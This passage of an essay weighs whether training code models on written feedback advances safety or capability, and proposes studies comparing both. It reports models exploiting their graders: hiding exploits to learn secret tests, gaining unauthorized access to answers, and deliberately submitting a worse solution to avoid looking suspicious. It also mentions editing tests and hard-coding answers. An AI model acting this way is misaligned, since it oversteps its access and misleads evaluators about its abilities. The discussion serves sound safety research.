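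Coding ability also enables more than it did in 2023. When a critic such as CriticGPT finds a security flaw, the information a programmer needs to fix it could also help an attacker. Højmark and colleagues describe two recent cases in which models broke into or exploited the systems that graded them. The evaluation group METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious.

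Coding models now also carry out AI research, as in *TasteVal* and Anthropic's work on alignment failures. Better programming speeds up this research whether its aim is safety or capability.

### Replies to the objection

Code is a good place to begin testing a training method because unit tests check the results easily and reliably. But Uesato and colleagues recommend process-based feedback mainly for tasks that lack a reliable measure of success. Success on code, where tests remove the bad repairs, is weak evidence that a method will work on those tasks. Ye and Benton's experiments with stories and research plans are therefore more relevant to oversight.

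The 2023 study also had a small direct effect. Its method raised the pass rate of a 6.1-billion-parameter model by ten points on beginner-level tasks, and nobody was likely to do harm with the resulting model. But the objection is to the method, which others can apply to larger models. Chen and colleagues expected automated feedback to make the method much cheaper.

Others would probably have developed ILF anyway. Anthropic had already published Constitutional AI, whose first stage the ILF researchers describe as a single iteration of their algorithm. Christiano likewise says that RLHF was bound to come sooner or later, and guesses that his own work brought powerful AI forward by a few days at most. But if others would soon have developed ILF, they would also have developed any safety advantages it has, which makes the benefits of the original work smaller too. The commenter who disagreed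 with Christiano recalled that people working on RLHF had earlier said nearly the opposite, that nobody else was likely to do the work if they didn't.

Another reply is that safety researchers can use the same techniques. Training on critiques made Anthropic's chatbot less harmful, and critic models can help people check code they couldn't review well alone. Christiano argues that researchers have to build basic methods before they can study how those methods fail, and that holding back useful techniques may only lead to more sudden progress later. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that safety researchers need to advance general capabilities to do this. They argue that plenty of other people are already advancing them, and that researchers can study many neglected safety problems with existing models.

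These replies make a good case that the 2023 paper did little harm, but they are less convincing as a defence of further work to improve code generation, unless that work also measures safety.

### Telling a safety gain from a capability gain

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring a method's effects on both a specific safety goal and general capability in the same study. For written feedback on code, researchers could train one model with comments and unit tests and another with unit tests alone, then compare versions with equal pass rates on new problems. They could count how often each model edits the tests or hard-codes the answers, look for security flaws in programs that pass, and measure how much each model changes its behaviour to suit the grader. The comments would have improved safety if the model trained with them did better on these measures at the same pass rate, but only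 capability if it just reached a higher pass rate. Ren and colleagues' correlations could help researchers choose the measures, since a benchmark that closely tracks general ability can't separate the two effects.

A few studies come close to this design. Uesato and colleagues compared models with nearly equal accuracy and found fewer reasoning errors with process-based training. Farquhar and colleagues kept the supervision identical and measured both the reward the model was trained on and the real quality of its programs. Neither study used written comments. Bai and colleagues used them and had people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, but found that writing critiques before revising made little difference for their larger models. Højmark and colleagues tracked a safety problem through a run meant to increase capability, but had no comparison run that used feedback. Chen and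 colleagues reported only pass rates for their trained models.
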